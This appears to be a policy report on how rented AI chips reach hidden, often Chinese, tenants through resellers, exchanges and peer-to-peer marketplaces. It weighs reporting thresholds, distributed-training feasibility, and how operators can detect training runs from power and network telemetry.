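C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. This method can't detect renters, because renting a chip doesn't move it and customs forms don't record who logs in to it.

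The report estimates that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than 300 times the value of the diverted shipments. It also describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. This information helps establish whether Megaspeed could lawfully receive the chips, but it doesn't identify the company's customers.

C4ADS says that its findings almost certainly understate the flow, because it counted only chips named in the available documents and searched only six months of Chinese government records. The gap between $13.4 million and $4.6 billion does not show that renting is hundreds of times more common than smuggling, because smugglers have a strong reason to leave the chip's name off the paperwork, while an importer with a legal business has to declare what it brings in.

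Bloomberg reported the second effort, a review by the enforcement arm of BIS, in August 2026. According to The Next Web, officials were compiling one list of countries with black markets that move chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A senior White House official had accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using the same kind remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

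The second list is unusual because it covered conduct that was then lawful. It was also a list of countries, so a finished version could show BIS where to look but not how many tenants were there or how many of them used a false front. The agency had to begin by working out which countries were involved, which suggests it knew very little. If operators had been filing tenancy reports, officials could have produced such a list quickly.

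### How much computing is resold

No published estimate appears to give the share of AI computing that users rent through intermediaries. The IAPS estimate of how much computing China rents comes closest, but it includes Chinese companies that rent directly from an operator and leaves out tenants from other countries.

An estimate would also depend heavily on what counts as resale. Patel and Nishball put Microsoft's payments to neoclouds at about $2.4 billion a year in 2024, twice the reported value of all Datasection's contracts with its large customer. Any capacity Microsoft passed on to its own cloud customers was resold, though not to hide anyone's identity, and the rest was not resold. The same contracts could therefore raise the resold share a great deal or leave it unchanged.

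The share of computing that is resold would be a poor guide to the share whose users are hidden. A market that resells half its capacity through large companies that know their customers and would name them on request could hide less than one that resells only 2%, all of it through shell companies. A government deciding how much to spend on chain reporting needs to know the hidden share, and nobody has that figure.

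### Why four cases can't give a rate

Suppose 1,000 tenancies worldwide are above the November threshold. The four reported cases might be the only ones with a missing name, a rate of 0.4%, or they might be four of 400, a rate of 40%. It is impossible to tell from the reporting which is right, because journalists publish the cases they find and don't count the tenancies they checked and found to be ordinary.

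These cases also came to light in ways that make large deals more likely to be discovered. Nscale had to file its loan agreement because it wanted to sell shares in New York. Had it stayed private, Spring's name might not have become public. Reuters was able to review Megaspeed's internal documents. Large contracts produce more documents like these, involve more people and interest more readers than small ones, so a tenant with 800 chips is much less likely to be named in a newspaper than one with 18,000.

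Nationality also affects which cases get reported. US export controls make Chinese tenants newsworthy, and reporters and officials search for them in particular. An Indian or Emirati company would break no US rule by renting 5,000 chips through three resellers, and probably nobody would write about it. A government that wants to track all large training runs therefore can't learn from the reported cases whether the developers it would miss are mostly Chinese or mostly from countries nobody has investigated.

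The deals that journalists uncovered are also likely to be the badly hidden ones. Both Spring and Apex were subsidiaries with traceable ownership. A company registered to a friend of the real tenant and paying from an unrelated account would have been much harder to find. We can't tell from these cases whether most hidden tenants use simple subsidiaries or whether only those who do get caught.

Some very large Chinese tenants, however, don't seem to use an intermediary. *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) describes a reported five-year rental in Southeast Asia. On those figures, Tencent would pay about $1.60 per chip-hour for many times more chips than at Glomfjord. Neither company has said which chips they are. If Tencent is renting directly from Oracle, as the article reports, it was willing to deal openly with an American cloud company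 while reportedly using a third party in Japan, so its reasons for using the third party may have had little to do with hiding from the US government.

All four cases began before the law changed tenants' incentives in November 2026. Until then, a Chinese tenant risked embarrassment if its name came out, but usually didn't risk losing its access to computing. The Next Web notes that such tenants kept their distance from operators even then. A tenant above the threshold now risks losing its access if the operator learns who its parent is, so it has a much stronger reason to rent through a company the operator can't connect to it. The four cases could therefore easily understate how much concealment a government will face from now on, and especially how often the operator itself will be deceived.

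The licence applications due by February 2027 should give BIS its first fairly systematic list of large Chinese tenants abroad, but only of those whose operators know about them and choose to apply. To estimate how many are missing, BIS would need something closer to a random audit, in which it sampled large tenancies from the books of operators that use American chips and traced the payments and ownership behind each one to the end. If auditors traced just 60 tenancies chosen at random and all of them matched the operators' files, BIS could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty of all such tenancies had the wrong name on file. The audit would still miss tenancies that operators kept off their books, and it would work only where BIS could get access to those books.

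## Can brokers and peer-to-peer marketplaces supply enough computing to matter?

In the cases journalists have traced, large tenants rented under private contracts, either directly from the operator or through one other company. A tenant could also use a broker, an exchange or a peer-to-peer marketplace. Brokers and exchanges can supply far more computing than the US threshold of 12 million TPP (total processing performance). Peer-to-peer marketplaces have fewer chips, many of them gaming cards. These chips are scattered, which makes them poor for training a large model but much better for running one.

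### Brokers of large contracts

Nvidia runs a matching service that works much like a broker, though its terms mention no fee. Under NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, users register with a business email address. Operators list their region, hardware and spare capacity without giving their names. A customer anonymously sends a reservation request to one or more operators, and the two sides learn each other's identity only when an operator accepts. They then agree on a price and sign a contract to which Nvidia is not a party.

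Nvidia could file most of a tenancy report even though it never holds the capacity. Once a contract is signed, the users must tell Nvidia how much capacity the contract covers, when it starts and how long it lasts, and Nvidia also has the organisation's name from registration. It would not necessarily know who owns the customer, what the chips are for, or whether the customer later rents them to somebody else. A government could still compare Nvidia's record with the operator's.

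Operators in Asia have been looking for new tenants since the November 2026 rule took effect. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that data centres there were offering American companies capacity meant for Chinese customers. The source is Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for AI computing. He said operators selling to Tencent and other Chinese companies had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". They were also looking for tenants in Western Europe. He would not name the sellers or the buyers.

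Jain's company stands to gain from a busy resale market, so his account needs other evidence. His own price index provides a little. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. But it was $4.55 a year earlier, so there is hardly a glut. Nobody has said how many chips are on offer. If they come from contracts like Tencent's with Datasection, a single block could be several times the US threshold.

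A register that operators updated once a year would still list the Chinese customers after the new tenants had moved in.

### Exchanges for reserved blocks

SF Compute, a San Francisco company, builds GPU clusters and lets its customers sell back time they have reserved. It sells computing by the node, a server with eight GPUs. According to SF Compute's *Orders*, a customer enters the number of nodes, the start time, the duration and the highest price it will pay per node-hour. If somebody is selling at that price, the order fills immediately. Otherwise SF Compute cancels it, or leaves it on the order book if the customer prefers to wait.

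A customer with unused computing time enters a sell order in the same way. When a buyer takes it, the seller receives credits, minus a fee, and loses access to the machines for the period sold. Resale is routine, and SF Compute reports that by selling idle capacity, customers recover an average of 25% of what they spend.

Every customer has a contract with SF Compute's trading company and pays in advance or by credit card. SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025) requires customers to get permission to resell and bars them from sharing an account or letting outsiders use it. A new tenant that buys 100 nodes from an existing one must therefore open its own account. The company that runs the machines has each tenant's name, however often the capacity is resold, which is much better than the situation with the Singapore reseller in the running example.

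The name may be of little use, though. Applicants go through an onboarding process and promise that neither they nor their owners are on US blacklists or in certain embargoed countries. Those countries include Cuba, Iran and Russia but not China, so a Chinese company that wasn't on a blacklist could probably have made this promise truthfully. SF Compute last updated the terms a year before the November rule, and it gives no warranty about who its customers are.

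There is good reason to ask for more reporting now. About 95 nodes of H100s reach the US threshold, and SF Compute's contracts range from one node for an hour to thousands of nodes for several years, according to its *Supercomputers you can sublease*.

An exchange's customers can also include resellers. SF Compute runs one called Givemeanode, which buys time on the exchange, provides nodes for its own customers' work and sells whatever it doesn't need. If another company did the same with SF Compute's permission, the exchange would have that company's name but not its customers' names.

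### Peer-to-peer marketplaces

Vast.ai lists machines that other people own. Its *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue* invites hosts with anything from a single workstation to a professional data centre. A host verifies its identity, signs a hosting agreement, installs Vast.ai's software and sets a price. A renter picks a machine from the listings, and Vast.ai handles the billing and passes the revenue to the host.

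Renters' terms of service are with Vast.ai Inc., according to its *Data Processing Agreement*. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Vast.ai*, their review of the service, that renters can pay by card or in cryptocurrency. They found that a renter could see an identification number and a country for each data centre, but not the name of the company behind it, and they had to guess who owned the Czech machine they tested.

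Vast.ai, a marketplace, deals with both hosts and renters, who don't need to know each other. It would be the natural company to report a large renter, even though it owns none of the machines, because a host with four servers has no contract that names the renter and cannot see what the renter is using elsewhere.

Akash Network, which calls itself a decentralised cloud, holds reverse auctions. The renter specifies the chips, region and maximum price, and independent providers bid for the work, according to Akash Network's *The Open Cloud for AI's Next Frontier*. Renters pay in Akash's cryptocurrency, AKT, or in USDC, a stablecoin tied to the dollar. If a renter pays from a digital wallet, the winning provider may have only the wallet's address, and it is hard to see who could link that address to a company.

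Owners on io.net can earn money without a renter. According to io.net's *Overview*, the network pays them in its own token for every hour they keep approved machines available. To qualify, an owner must deposit some of the tokens, connect a digital wallet and pass tests showing that the machine works. These payments attract machines whether or not anybody wants to rent them. In July 2024, io.net withdrew the payments for one type of processor after reports that people were trying to collect them dishonestly.

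Marketplaces can check the identities of both hosts and renters. The *Terms of Service* (2026) of MicroDC, a little-known platform, require both to upload government identification and pass a check that they are a live person. But a tenancy report needs to identify the company a person works for, and these checks identify only the person.

### How many chips the marketplaces have

The figures for these marketplaces are poor because they mostly come from the platforms or from cryptocurrency websites, and they tend to mix very different chips. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, puts Vast.ai's stock at more than 17,000 GPUs from over 1,400 providers, an average of about 12 each. *Vast.ai's 2025 Year in Review* (2025) mentions over 1,000 machines with the RTX 5090, a gaming card. It also mentions newly added H200s and B200s, which are data-centre chips, but gives no number for them.

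Akash Network reports that it had more than 1,000 GPUs in 2025, with 60% in use on average. Own Your Mind, a website that scores how decentralised such projects are, lists 327,000 GPUs in more than 138 countries for io.net, but only about 6,720 active on a given day. If those figures are right, about 2% of the advertised supply was available to rent.

A generous way to compare these figures with the US threshold is to treat the average chip as an H100.

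| Marketplace | GPUs advertised | In use or active | TPP if the average chip were an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | 17,000 | Not known | 269 million, for all advertised |
| io.net | 327,000 | About 6,720 | 106 million, for those active |
| Akash | 1,000 | About 600 | 9.5 million, for those in use |

The real totals are probably much lower. An RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, less than half of an H100's, and many listed cards are older. io.net also accepts Apple computers with M4 chips, which it has priced at 10 to 15 cents an hour.

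Even on the generous assumption, a tenant renting every chip in use on Akash would fall short of the threshold. Akash's record day in 2025 brought in about $13,000, while the developer in the running example pays about $64,000 a day. Vast.ai's total is well above the threshold, but a tenant would have to rent a large share of the marketplace to reach it.

Frontier developers need much more than the threshold. They rarely publish how much computing they used to train their newest models, so the best comparison is an older model, Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 on 16,384 H100s, or about 259 million TPP. Vast.ai's entire stock would roughly match that if every card were an H100. Clusters have grown since then. State of AI's *Compute Index* reports that in a single quarter of 2026, Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs to a site in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI to use. If those chips are at least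 as fast as B200s, they are equivalent to about 300,000 H100s.

A listed chip may also be impossible to rent. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Akash Network*, tried to rent a single H200, then an H100 and several gaming cards, and gave up after a few hours without receiving a bid. Shortages make this worse. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand capacity was sold out early in 2026.

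### Why scattered chips are worth less for training

The usual way to train a model on many chips is to give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different share of the data. At each step, every group calculates how it would adjust the model's parameters, the numbers learned during training. The groups then average their adjustments so that the copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until this exchange is complete.

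In a data centre, data typically moves at hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. A home internet connection carries a few hundred megabits per second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between servers.

When participants train a model with 8.6 billion parameters together, the adjustments to the model come to about 17 gigabytes, at two bytes each. The standard averaging method moves about twice that amount over each participant's connection, which takes about 15 minutes at 300 megabits per second. The computing between exchanges can take less than a second, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

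Unreliability is a separate problem, because one missing machine can halt all the others. This happens even in the best data centres. Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, although Meta could swap in spare machines. On a peer-to-peer marketplace, home users may also withdraw their graphics cards when they want to use them.

Memory is another limit. Training typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 72 billion parameters takes more than a terabyte. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so the model would have to be split among dozens of these cards, which would need to exchange data even more often.

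### Training across distant sites

Researchers have reduced these problems a great deal, mostly by making the copies exchange less. In a method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind developed, each site trains its own copy for H steps before it contacts the others. With M sites, the update they share is

Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (θ_old − θ_site)

where θ_old is the set of parameters at the last exchange and θ_site is what a site has reached since. A further optimisation step then applies Δ to the shared model. If H is 100, the sites exchange data a hundredth as often.

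The copies of the model diverge between synchronisations, which limits how large H, the number of steps between them, can be. In the small tests of *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), chips using ordinary DiLoCo spent 36% to 53% of their time computing when they synchronised every 100 steps, and 74% to 85% when they synchronised every 500. In a variant that exchanges data in the background, the copies differed more as the exchanges became less frequent.

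Sites can also send less data each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model of that name was trained over the internet. For each block of 4,096 values, each participant sent only the 64 largest, kept a record of what it left out, and added that to later updates. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, or about 146 times less. Since participants sent updates only every 30 steps, each sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent everything at every step.

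The table below shows the results of the main runs. The last column is an estimate based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a piece of a word in the training text.

| Run | Parameters | Participants | Efficiency | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers | Computing 82% of the time | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once | Computing 94.5% of the time | 5 × 10^23 |
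| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | 12 billion | 4 US regions | Not given | Not given |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 over 40 days | 63% of a run on H100s in one place | 3 × 10^22 |

The two efficiency measures differ. Covenant-72B's 94.5% is the share of each round that a participant spent computing, 20 minutes out of a little over 21. It doesn't subtract work that was later discarded. On average, 24.4 participants were active at each step, but the system used contributions from only 16.9, partly because strangers could join and might send bad or copied work. If all participants had equal hardware, only about 65% of the available computing went into training the model, which is close to the figure for Pluralis-8B. A company that rented all the machines wouldn't have to guard against strangers and would waste less computing.

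Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, on a standard test of general knowledge. But training it used about a two-hundredth of the 10^26-operation threshold in the abandoned 2025 rule. Each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200s, which are data-center chips rather than consumer gaming cards. Twenty participants with eight chips each would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5.8 million, less than half of the US threshold for a single tenant.

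Pluralis-8B is the better test of what a peer-to-peer marketplace could do, since most of its participants used consumer GPUs. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages, so no participant had to hold all of it, and compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The result is impressive, but the model is small by current standards.

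*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the other extreme, in which Google DeepMind used its own data centres and links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Each site keeps training while a central program merges whichever updates have arrived, so a failed site doesn't hold up the rest. Models of up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight independent groups did useful work 88% of the time, against 58% for a conventional run that could continue on fewer chips.

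These runs suggest that combining a few medium-sized blocks of data-centre chips is becoming practical, while training a frontier model on thousands of home machines still looks a long way off. Large developers may have gone further in private. Regulators are more likely to face a big training run assembled through five or ten contracts with ordinary operators, perhaps arranged by a broker, than one spread across home machines.

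### Work that needs no close links

Running a finished model is much easier to spread across sites than training one. If a model fits on one server, each server can answer requests without contacting the others, so 100 servers in 100 towns can do nearly as much as 100 in one building. Vast.ai already sells a service that sends each request to suitable hardware and moves work between regions.

The same is true of generating training data. A developer can have many copies of a model write text or attempt programming problems, then collect the results and train on them in one place. Trying out many small models is similar, since each experiment can run on its own machine.

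Computing from brokers and peer-to-peer marketplaces matters more for export control than for oversight of training runs. BIS counts computing supplied to a Chinese company whether the company uses it to train models or to run them, with an exception for recommender systems. A regulator that only wants to know about giant training runs can pay less attention to chips with slow connections between them.

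### Whether a government can ignore small rentals

The case for ignoring peer-to-peer marketplaces is strong. A single order by Megaspeed covered about 18,000 H200s, which is more chips than Vast.ai advertises in total and probably several times its computing power. Tencent's reported contract with Oracle is for about 100,000 chips. A government with a small staff would learn far more from a few such contracts than from 120,000 Vast.ai accounts.

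A single small rental is also of little use for frontier training. At 40% of peak speed, 100 H100s would need about 80 years to perform 10^26 operations. They could be used for other things a government might worry about, such as adapting an existing model for cyberattacks, but a tenancy report is a poor way to detect such uses.

Exempting marketplaces as a class would be a mistake, however, because SF Compute, which calls itself a marketplace in its terms, offers contracts for thousands of nodes. The size of the rental is a better test for exemption, as it is for small resellers.

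A small order may also be part of a large tenancy. Givemeanode limits its orders to 24 hours each, for ordinary commercial reasons, and can keep buying for as long as it has work. Suppose a tenant on an exchange held 100 nodes for 90 days through daily orders. Each order would be for 2,400 node-hours, and the total would be 216,000 node-hours, or 1.7 million chip-hours. Under a rule that applied to each order separately, this tenancy would count as 90 one-day rentals.

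The seller can easily add these up. SF Compute's order records already contain the number of nodes and the start and end times, and the company limits how much guaranteed computing each customer can hold. "Callable" reservations, which other customers can buy away from the tenant, don't count towards that limit, but a reporting rule should count them for as long as the tenant has the machines. It should also subtract time that the tenant has resold.

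### Adding up rentals from several sellers

A seller cannot calculate this total for a tenant that also rents elsewhere. If a Chinese-owned developer rents 300 H100s from each of four operators at unlinked sites in Malaysia, each operator supplies 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, while the developer has 19 million.

So a threshold fails when a tenant uses many sellers and each seller applies the threshold separately. A government can fix much of this with two thresholds. Sellers would report at a low one, and the regulator would add up the reports and act at a high one.

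For example, sellers might report any tenant with more than 1.2 million TPP, a tenth of the current threshold. That is about 76 H100s, which cost $1.8 million a year to rent, so the tenant would nearly always be a company that could provide documents. An operator with 10,000 H100s could have at most 131 such tenants at once. In the Malaysian case, all four operators would file, and the regulator would see 19 million TPP. A lower threshold would leave less computing uncounted but cover more small companies, and the right level depends on how many reports the regulator can check.

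The reports need a common identifier for each company, or the regulator will spend its time deciding whether two spellings refer to the same one. The legal entity identifier that European banks already use would work if the report also gave the ultimate parent's code. The regulator should then add up the computing rented under each parent. Otherwise, a developer that rented through a different subsidiary at each of four operators would look like four small tenants, even if every code were correct.

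If the regulator kept the totals, competitors also wouldn't have to share anything with each other, as they would under Egan and Heim's proposal that providers compare their customer lists. The regulator could tell all four operators that the developer now needed a licence without telling any of them where else it rented.

Resale could make the totals too high. In the running example, the operator reports 1,000 chips rented to the reseller, and the reseller reports the same 1,000 rented to the developer. A regulator that added the entries would count 2,000. Each report should therefore refer to the contract above it in the chain, so that the regulator can count only the last tenant's chips. A broker's report of the same deal would need the reference too.

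On a peer-to-peer marketplace, any duty to report has to fall on the platform. A tenant could reach 1.2 million TPP by renting about 180 RTX 5090s spread over dozens of hosts. No host would have more than a few of them, but Vast.ai would see all 180 on one account.

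## What a data-centre operator can know about tenants it does not deal with

A marketplace such as Vast.ai has an account for every renter, but an operator that sells through a reseller may have only one account for 1,000 chips. The operator can find out who is using the chips by requiring the reseller to supply a name or by monitoring its own machines.

### What Amazon and Microsoft ask of their resellers

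The biggest cloud companies already collect the names of customers they don't sell to directly. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells partly through distributors, which supply resellers, which in turn supply customers. Under the programme terms for those resellers (AWS, 2021), either the end customer had an AWS account in its own name and accepted AWS's terms of use, or the distributor held the account and the end customer's contract was with the reseller.

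Even in the second arrangement, the distributor had to send AWS a monthly report on every account, whoever held it. The report had to include the end customer's company name, email domain, city, postcode and country, and the name of the reseller. The reseller had to give the distributor this information on request. These details and the quantities and dates in AWS's own billing records cover most of a tenancy report.

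The customer's parent company was not among the listed details, so a distributor could have named Spring without mentioning ByteDance.

AWS may have changed those terms since May 2021, but its *Program Guide for End Customers* (2024) still describes both arrangements. A customer with its own account must use its full legal name and an email address at a domain it owns. The billing and tax details on the account are the distributor's, so AWS has the customer's name but not the bank account the customer pays from. AWS describes a similar choice in an undated blog post about another of its resale programmes. When the reseller owns the accounts, they all use the reseller's email domain, so the account details alone wouldn't identify the customer.

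AWS also tried to limit further resale. The 2021 terms required resellers to make sure that customers using a distributor's account didn't sell or transfer their log-ins, except to agents and subcontractors working for them. The exception is reasonable, but it could let engineers at a hidden parent company log in as its shell company's subcontractors. AWS's standard customer agreement makes the account holder responsible for everything its end users do, but this doesn't identify those users.

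Microsoft gets the customer's name more directly. According to its *Cloud Solution Provider (CSP) program guide, agreements, price lists, and offers*, a partner can't place an order until the customer has accepted Microsoft's customer agreement. Microsoft's *indirect provider tasks in partner center* explains that a distributor that sells through resellers assigns each one to particular customers and subscriptions in Microsoft's online system. Microsoft should therefore have a record linking the distributor, the reseller and the customer.

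Microsoft also vets resellers that want to buy from it directly. Its *Cloud Solution Provider authorization requirements* include business vetting, a year of selling through a distributor and $1 million in annual revenue, and Microsoft may check the sales behind the revenue figure. These conditions make it hard to set up a throwaway reseller that buys directly, but they do not cover who owns the reseller's customers.

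So both companies normally learn who the reseller says its customer is. CNAS describes American cloud providers' knowledge of their customers as "informal awareness". That term seems slightly too weak for a monthly report required by contract, but it fits the government's position, since neither programme sends the names to an official.

### Smaller clouds and audit rights

Specialist GPU clouds collect much the same information about their direct customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) drew on the privacy policies of CoreWeave, Lambda and FluidStack as well as those of the largest cloud providers. It found that providers typically collect names, payment details, log-in addresses and sometimes identity documents. If the direct customer is a reseller, the provider holds the reseller's details.

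SF Compute requires customers to get permission to resell, which gives it a chance to ask who the new user will be. A neocloud could include the same requirement in a contract for 1,000 chips. It would probably negotiate a contract of that size individually, so its published terms are a weak guide to what it could know.

With a right of audit, the operator could also check the name it was given against the reseller's contract with the developer, and see where the payments came from.

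### What the operator can see of a tenant's work

Whatever an operator rents out, it knows how many chips a customer has and for how many hours, because it bills for them. Heim and colleagues consider these records very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify. The operator can also use them to work out the largest job the customer could have run.

Log-in records are less reliable. They contain internet addresses and times, but a tenant can route its traffic through another country, and a reseller can route all its customers' traffic through its own servers.

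Much of what else the operator can know depends on what it rents out. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, and several can share one server. The tenant controls what runs inside it, while the operator controls the software underneath and can record how much data each machine sends and where. The operator may also be able to measure how busy each chip is, but if a virtual machine controls the chip directly, some readings may be available only from inside that machine.

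A tenant that rents whole servers can install its own operating system and leave out the operator's monitoring software. The operator still runs the network switches, which can reveal some of what the tenant is doing. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where the provider knew which machines each tenant had rented but not which jobs were running on them. The switches logged the source, destination, size and time of each transfer. To identify the jobs, the researchers' program grouped chips that exchanged data, then merged groups that occupied exactly the same servers, because traffic inside a server never reaches a switch.

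The program identified every training job correctly from one minute of logs. The platform existed to train language models, so this did not test whether the program could tell training from other work. But an operator that had rented 1,000 chips to a reseller could use the same method to see whether the chips were working as one group or several.

### What a landlord can learn from the power supply

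A landlord that supplies only space and power has no access to the switches or servers. But it can measure electricity use, which dips about once a second during training, when the chips stop to exchange results.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. From five minutes of simulated power readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The simulated building devoted 90% of its peak AI power to one job, so training would probably be harder to detect in a hall shared by 20 tenants.

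The meter has to take at least two readings a second. One that records an average every 15 minutes for the electricity bill would not show the rhythm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a landlord checking every five minutes would get about three false alarms a day from a building with no large training runs. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this problem by combining a whole day's observations. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, they still detected at least 87% of the runs that used the best disguise they found.

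### How reliably researchers can recognise training

In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited early experiments in which programs classified AI jobs with 95% accuracy. They warned that the experimenters had mostly run the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial cloud. They also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

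The newer tests are better, partly because the researchers tried to fool their own programs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine standard chip readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The researchers ran 162 kinds of work on nine types of GPU, and their program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When tested on the hardest disguises, which it had not been shown before, the program detected 43% to 87% of the training.

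In one of the situations they consider, which is close to the operator's, the tenant controls its own software but not the underlying machine. The false-positive rate was about 3% for each 30-second window. At that rate, a chip that never did training would be flagged nearly four times an hour, so an operator would have to wait for repeated flags. Even repeated flags might be wrong if an unusual program that did no training kept triggering them.

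An operator can't always trust readings from a chip whose software the tenant controls, and a government may not trust the operator either. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. Their program used the probe's readings to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. Somebody would have to install and guard such probes, so they are more practical for an inspection regime than for an ordinary rental.

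Disguise also slows training, by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. If the slowdown were the same on 1,000 chips, the developer in the running example would waste roughly $6 million to $16 million of its $23 million annual rent. Some tenants might pay that to avoid losing access altogether.

Recognising training is of limited use for the November 2026 rule, though, because the rule also covers running a model. These tests didn't try to identify recommender systems, which the rule exempts.

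### Why the operator needs both kinds of evidence

Power and network readings might show an operator that a tenant used 1,000 chips for a three-month training run, but they can't show who owns the tenant or whether it is Chinese or French.

Contracts, by contrast, can identify a tenant but do not show how it actually uses the computing. The reseller may give the operator the developer's correct name, address and parent company, and a stated purpose of "running customer-service software", but the paperwork would stay the same if the developer started training a large model the next day.

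The same problem arises when a tenant splits a job among several operators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that a cloud company's apparently separate customers may all be working for one actor. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are optimistic about detecting this, but they assume that providers track the technical signs, identify their customers, and report large jobs to each other or to a central body.

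Suppose the developer trains a model for four months with one operator, then moves the half-finished model to another. The first operator could see a large upload, perhaps more than a terabyte, and the second a large download. But someone would need both operators' logs to match the two transfers, since their records might name different resellers.

Running both halves at once could produce more regular traffic, because the sites have to exchange updates. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that the volume of traffic and the addresses at each end might reveal such a run, but that detecting it would be difficult unless providers share information. In the INTELLECT-1 run, the participants synchronised only every 38 minutes, so an operator that inspected ten minutes of traffic would probably miss the exchange.

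### Whether combined evidence would expose a false report

The operator can easily check the number of chips and the dates in a tenancy report against its own records. A false statement of purpose is harder to detect, but a recent method looks promising.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current of one H200 while it did what its operator had declared, either running a finished model or sitting idle. A program then flagged any current that looked different, without needing examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 training episodes hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

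Simply scaling that rate up to 1,000 chips would give more than 100 false alarms an hour, so an operator would need to look for alarms on many chips at once. The method also depends on the original recording. The program could raise alarms almost constantly when Kimpson left some declared work out of the recording, and it could miss later training and give no warning when the recording secretly included training. A tenant that changes its software every week would need frequent new recordings, so the method suits a stable service better than a research laboratory.

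A false tenant name is the hardest part of a report to catch. Evidence from the machines helps only when the work doesn't fit the named tenant. If the report names a three-person web-design firm and the chips are doing a three-month training run, an official has good reason to ask questions. But if a shell company calls itself an AI laboratory, the work fits the description and the official learns nothing new about who owns the company.

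### The cost to privacy and trade secrets

An operator doesn't need to read anyone's code or data to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari's readings contain neither. Heim and colleagues reject routine inspection of customers' code and data, and suggest that "confidential computing" might eventually replace it. The chip would isolate the tenant's work and certify selected facts about it, such as which data the tenant used, but not who owned the tenant.

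But technical readings can reveal trade secrets. Tenants on the LLMPrism platform had kept their job settings from the provider, yet Jiang and colleagues still worked out how the tenants had divided their models among the chips and when each training step ended. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's structure and parameters. A tenant such as Anthropic, which rents from its competitor xAI, might reasonably object if its landlord or operator kept a detailed record of every run.

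An operator could limit the damage by analysing the readings on site, deleting them after a short period and reporting only the size, dates and broad type of the work. It could also take readings less often, since Gargiulo and Kulp's program lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate 256-fold. But an official who wanted to investigate a suspicious report six months later would need the details the operator had deleted.

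### The example chain, party by party

Suppose the Malaysian operator rents whole servers to the Singapore reseller, and its contract doesn't require the reseller to name anyone.

| Party | What its contracts and accounts contain | What it could learn from the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | The operator's name | Total power use and, with a fast meter, probably that a large training run is under way |
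| Operator | The reseller's name | That 1,000 chips are working as one group, since when, and the log-in addresses if the reseller doesn't mask them |
| Reseller | The developer's name, papers and bank account | Whatever its administrator's account lets it see, but not the switches or the power supply |
| Broker | The names of the reseller and the developer | Nothing |
| Developer | Its own ownership | Everything about the work |

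A disclosure clause, like the one in Amazon's 2021 terms, would give the operator the developer's name. The operator would then be the only supplier in the chain with both the name and direct evidence of what the chips were doing.

If the developer quietly rented half its chips to a fourth company, a comparison of chip totals wouldn't reveal it. But the operator might notice that the chips had split into two groups of 500 that no longer exchanged data, and that one group had log-ins from new addresses. This wouldn't prove resale, since the developer might be running two experiments with a new team, but it would give the operator a specific question to put to the reseller.

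If the developer is hiding a Chinese parent company, the reseller's bank statements are more likely to contain the most useful clue than power readings from the data hall. They might show a payment from the parent's account, so a disclosure clause should cover who pays the reseller as well as who signs the contract.

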